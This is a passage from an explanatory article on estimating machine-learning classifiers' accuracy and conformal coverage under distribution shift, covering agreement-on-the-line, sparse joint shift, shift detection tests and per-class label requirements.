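| Satellite images, later years | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
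| CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| Wildlife cameras, new sites | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |

For a satellite model that is 60% accurate on the original data, the line for accuracy gives 53.1% on later images and the line for agreement gives 54.8%, an error of less than two points. A good fit does not guarantee an equally good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, the two lines give 83.5% and 87.6% for a model with 95% original accuracy, an error of 4.1 points. Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 points across the datasets where the pattern holds.

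On the tumour task, a developer could see without labels that the agreement rates did not form a line, and decide not to rely on the estimate. Baek and colleagues report that their method was less accurate on such datasets but still beat its competitors.

Baek and colleagues rely on a pattern observed in hundreds of networks on more than 20 benchmarks, rather than on Steinhardt and Liang's assumption that models make independent errors. They don't know why the pattern occurs. For other kinds of model, such as random forests and nearest neighbours, agreement rates often fell on a line, but not the same line as accuracy. The pattern also cannot hold for every shift, because reversing all the labels would change the networks' accuracy without changing how often they agree.

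### When labels and a few features change together

Tabular data sometimes allow a more explicit assumption about the shift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, give the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Over two years, the share who leave rises in some US states and falls in others, but within each state, the customers who leave look the same as before. Neither label shift nor covariate shift need hold in this case. Chen and colleagues call this sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features may change together, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those few features, stays the same.

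An invented example shows what can go wrong if developers assume label shift instead. Two states have equally many customers. In both states, the model correctly classifies 98% of customers who stay, but it correctly classifies 60% of those who leave in state 1 and 30% of those who leave in state 2. The share of customers who leave then falls from 50% to 10% in state 1 and rises from 10% to 50% in state 2.

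The model's accuracy drops from 85.1% to 79.1% because more of the departures are now in the state where it misses most of them. Developers who pool the states and apply the confusion-matrix method get an estimate of 90.0%, but applying it to each state separately gives the correct 79.1%.

In this example the developers know that location is the feature that changed. SEES, a method from Chen and colleagues, has to find such features itself. It looks for weights that depend on the label and at most m features, and that make the old data match the new inputs as closely as possible. It then applies those weights to the model's errors on the old data. Chen and colleagues report that its performance estimates have up to 66% less error than those from standard approaches.

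The remaining features must also distinguish the classes well enough to determine the weights, so no more than half the features can shift. Developers cannot confirm from unlabelled data that the shift was sparse. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) later identified inconsistencies in the original algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution, and suggested improvements.

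### Detecting a shift and detecting harm

A simpler approach is to test whether the new inputs differ from the old ones. Rabanser and colleagues studied such tests in *Failing Loudly* and observed that many shifts are harmless, so detecting a shift doesn't by itself show that the classifier's error has increased. With enough data, a statistical test will detect differences that don't matter.

Suppose the share of class B rises from 10% to 10.3%, and the classifier from earlier gets 98% of class A and 60% of class B right. Its "B" answers rise from 7.80% to 7.97% of inputs. With a million new inputs, this increase is more than six standard errors, so a test would almost certainly detect a shift, though accuracy has fallen by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

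A test on the inputs may also miss a harmful shift, for example when doctors revise the criteria for a disease, as they did for sepsis. The strength of the evidence for a shift is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy has fallen. ATC and agreement between models are better guides because they measure changes in the classifier's behaviour, but they still depend on that behaviour changing when accuracy does.

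A good average can also hide harm to one class. Some systems use conformal prediction to return a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. The set should contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Developers score each old labeled example by one minus the probability that the model gave its true class, and find the threshold that 90% of the scores fall below. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score is below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.8 includes every class with a probability above 20%.

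Sharma and Dutta measured coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right label, for three vision-language models, including CLIP. On a dataset of sketches, overall coverage was about 86%, but coverage for the worst class was close to zero. None of the checks they ran on the old data predicted this failure.

### The price of a guarantee for every class

In *The Label Complexity of Class Conditional Coverage under Distribution Shift*, Han and Qu (2026) ask how many labels it would take to restore coverage for every class. Their main example is a system that recognises 60 human actions from the movement of a person's joints. They calibrated it for 90% coverage on one group of people and tested it on another. Overall coverage stayed near 90%, but coverage for the worst class was about 70%, and ten classes were below 80%.

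They first prove that no method can solve this problem efficiently without labels if both the inputs and p(y|x) can change. The difficulty is to guarantee coverage while keeping the sets small, since a set of all 60 actions would always contain the right one but would be useless.

The argument again involves two worlds with the same inputs. Suppose a fifth of new inputs have some unusual feature. In the first world, 30% of the members of class C have that feature, spread evenly among those inputs, and in the second, none do. A method that covers 90% of class C can miss at most 10% of it, so in the first world it has to include C in the sets for at least two-thirds of the unusual inputs. Without labels, the method cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it does the same in the second, where it adds C unnecessarily to at least 13% of all sets.

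Assumptions about the shift make some guarantees possible without new labels, but these guarantees may fail if the assumptions are wrong. Han and Qu point out that under label shift, thresholds set separately for each class on old data remain valid, and under covariate shift developers can use importance weights. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) derive a lower limit on coverage by assuming that the inputs within each class change only by a bounded amount.

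With labels, Han and Qu need only nine examples per class from the new distribution to guarantee 90% coverage, and they make no assumption about p(y|x). Developers set the threshold for each class at the highest of its nine scores. A tenth example from the same class is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores, so it has a one in ten chance of exceeding the threshold.

This guarantee holds on average over possible draws of the nine examples. Any one draw has a 13% chance of giving a threshold that covers less than 80% of the class. A single unusual example can also make the threshold much too lenient and the sets much too large.

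To keep the sets close to the smallest possible size, the number of labels per class must grow as

log(K)/ε²

where K is the number of classes and ε is the acceptable excess in set size for each class. Halving the excess takes four times as many labels, while going from 60 classes to 3,600 only doubles the number needed for each class. Han and Qu prove that some shifts really do require this many, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

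In their experiments, about 25 labels per class, or 1,500 for the 60 actions, gave coverage close to what developers could achieve with a large labelled sample. With 25 labels, the chance of covering less than 80% of a class falls to about 3%.

They also tested whether the classifier's own answers on unlabelled data could replace some of these labels. Even under ideal conditions, the gain was at most a factor of 1.08 for the classes whose coverage had collapsed, which would reduce 25 labels to about 23. The shift had made the classifier's answers least informative for these classes. They tested only one family of methods on two datasets, so another method might do better, but no method could change how the number of labels grows in the worst case.

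Separate thresholds for each class, set on old data alone, recovered a substantial part of the lost coverage when the people or the camera angle changed. They failed when Han and Qu moved the system to a different sensor, where overall coverage fell to about half its target and most of the prediction sets were empty. An operator could notice the empty sets without labels, but would need labels to tell which classes had lost coverage.

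The amount of labelling needed depends heavily on how common each class is. If a class makes up 0.1% of the new inputs, experts would have to label about 25,000 random inputs to find 25 examples of it. Labelling only the inputs the classifier assigns to that class would be quicker, but it would leave out the members the classifier misses.
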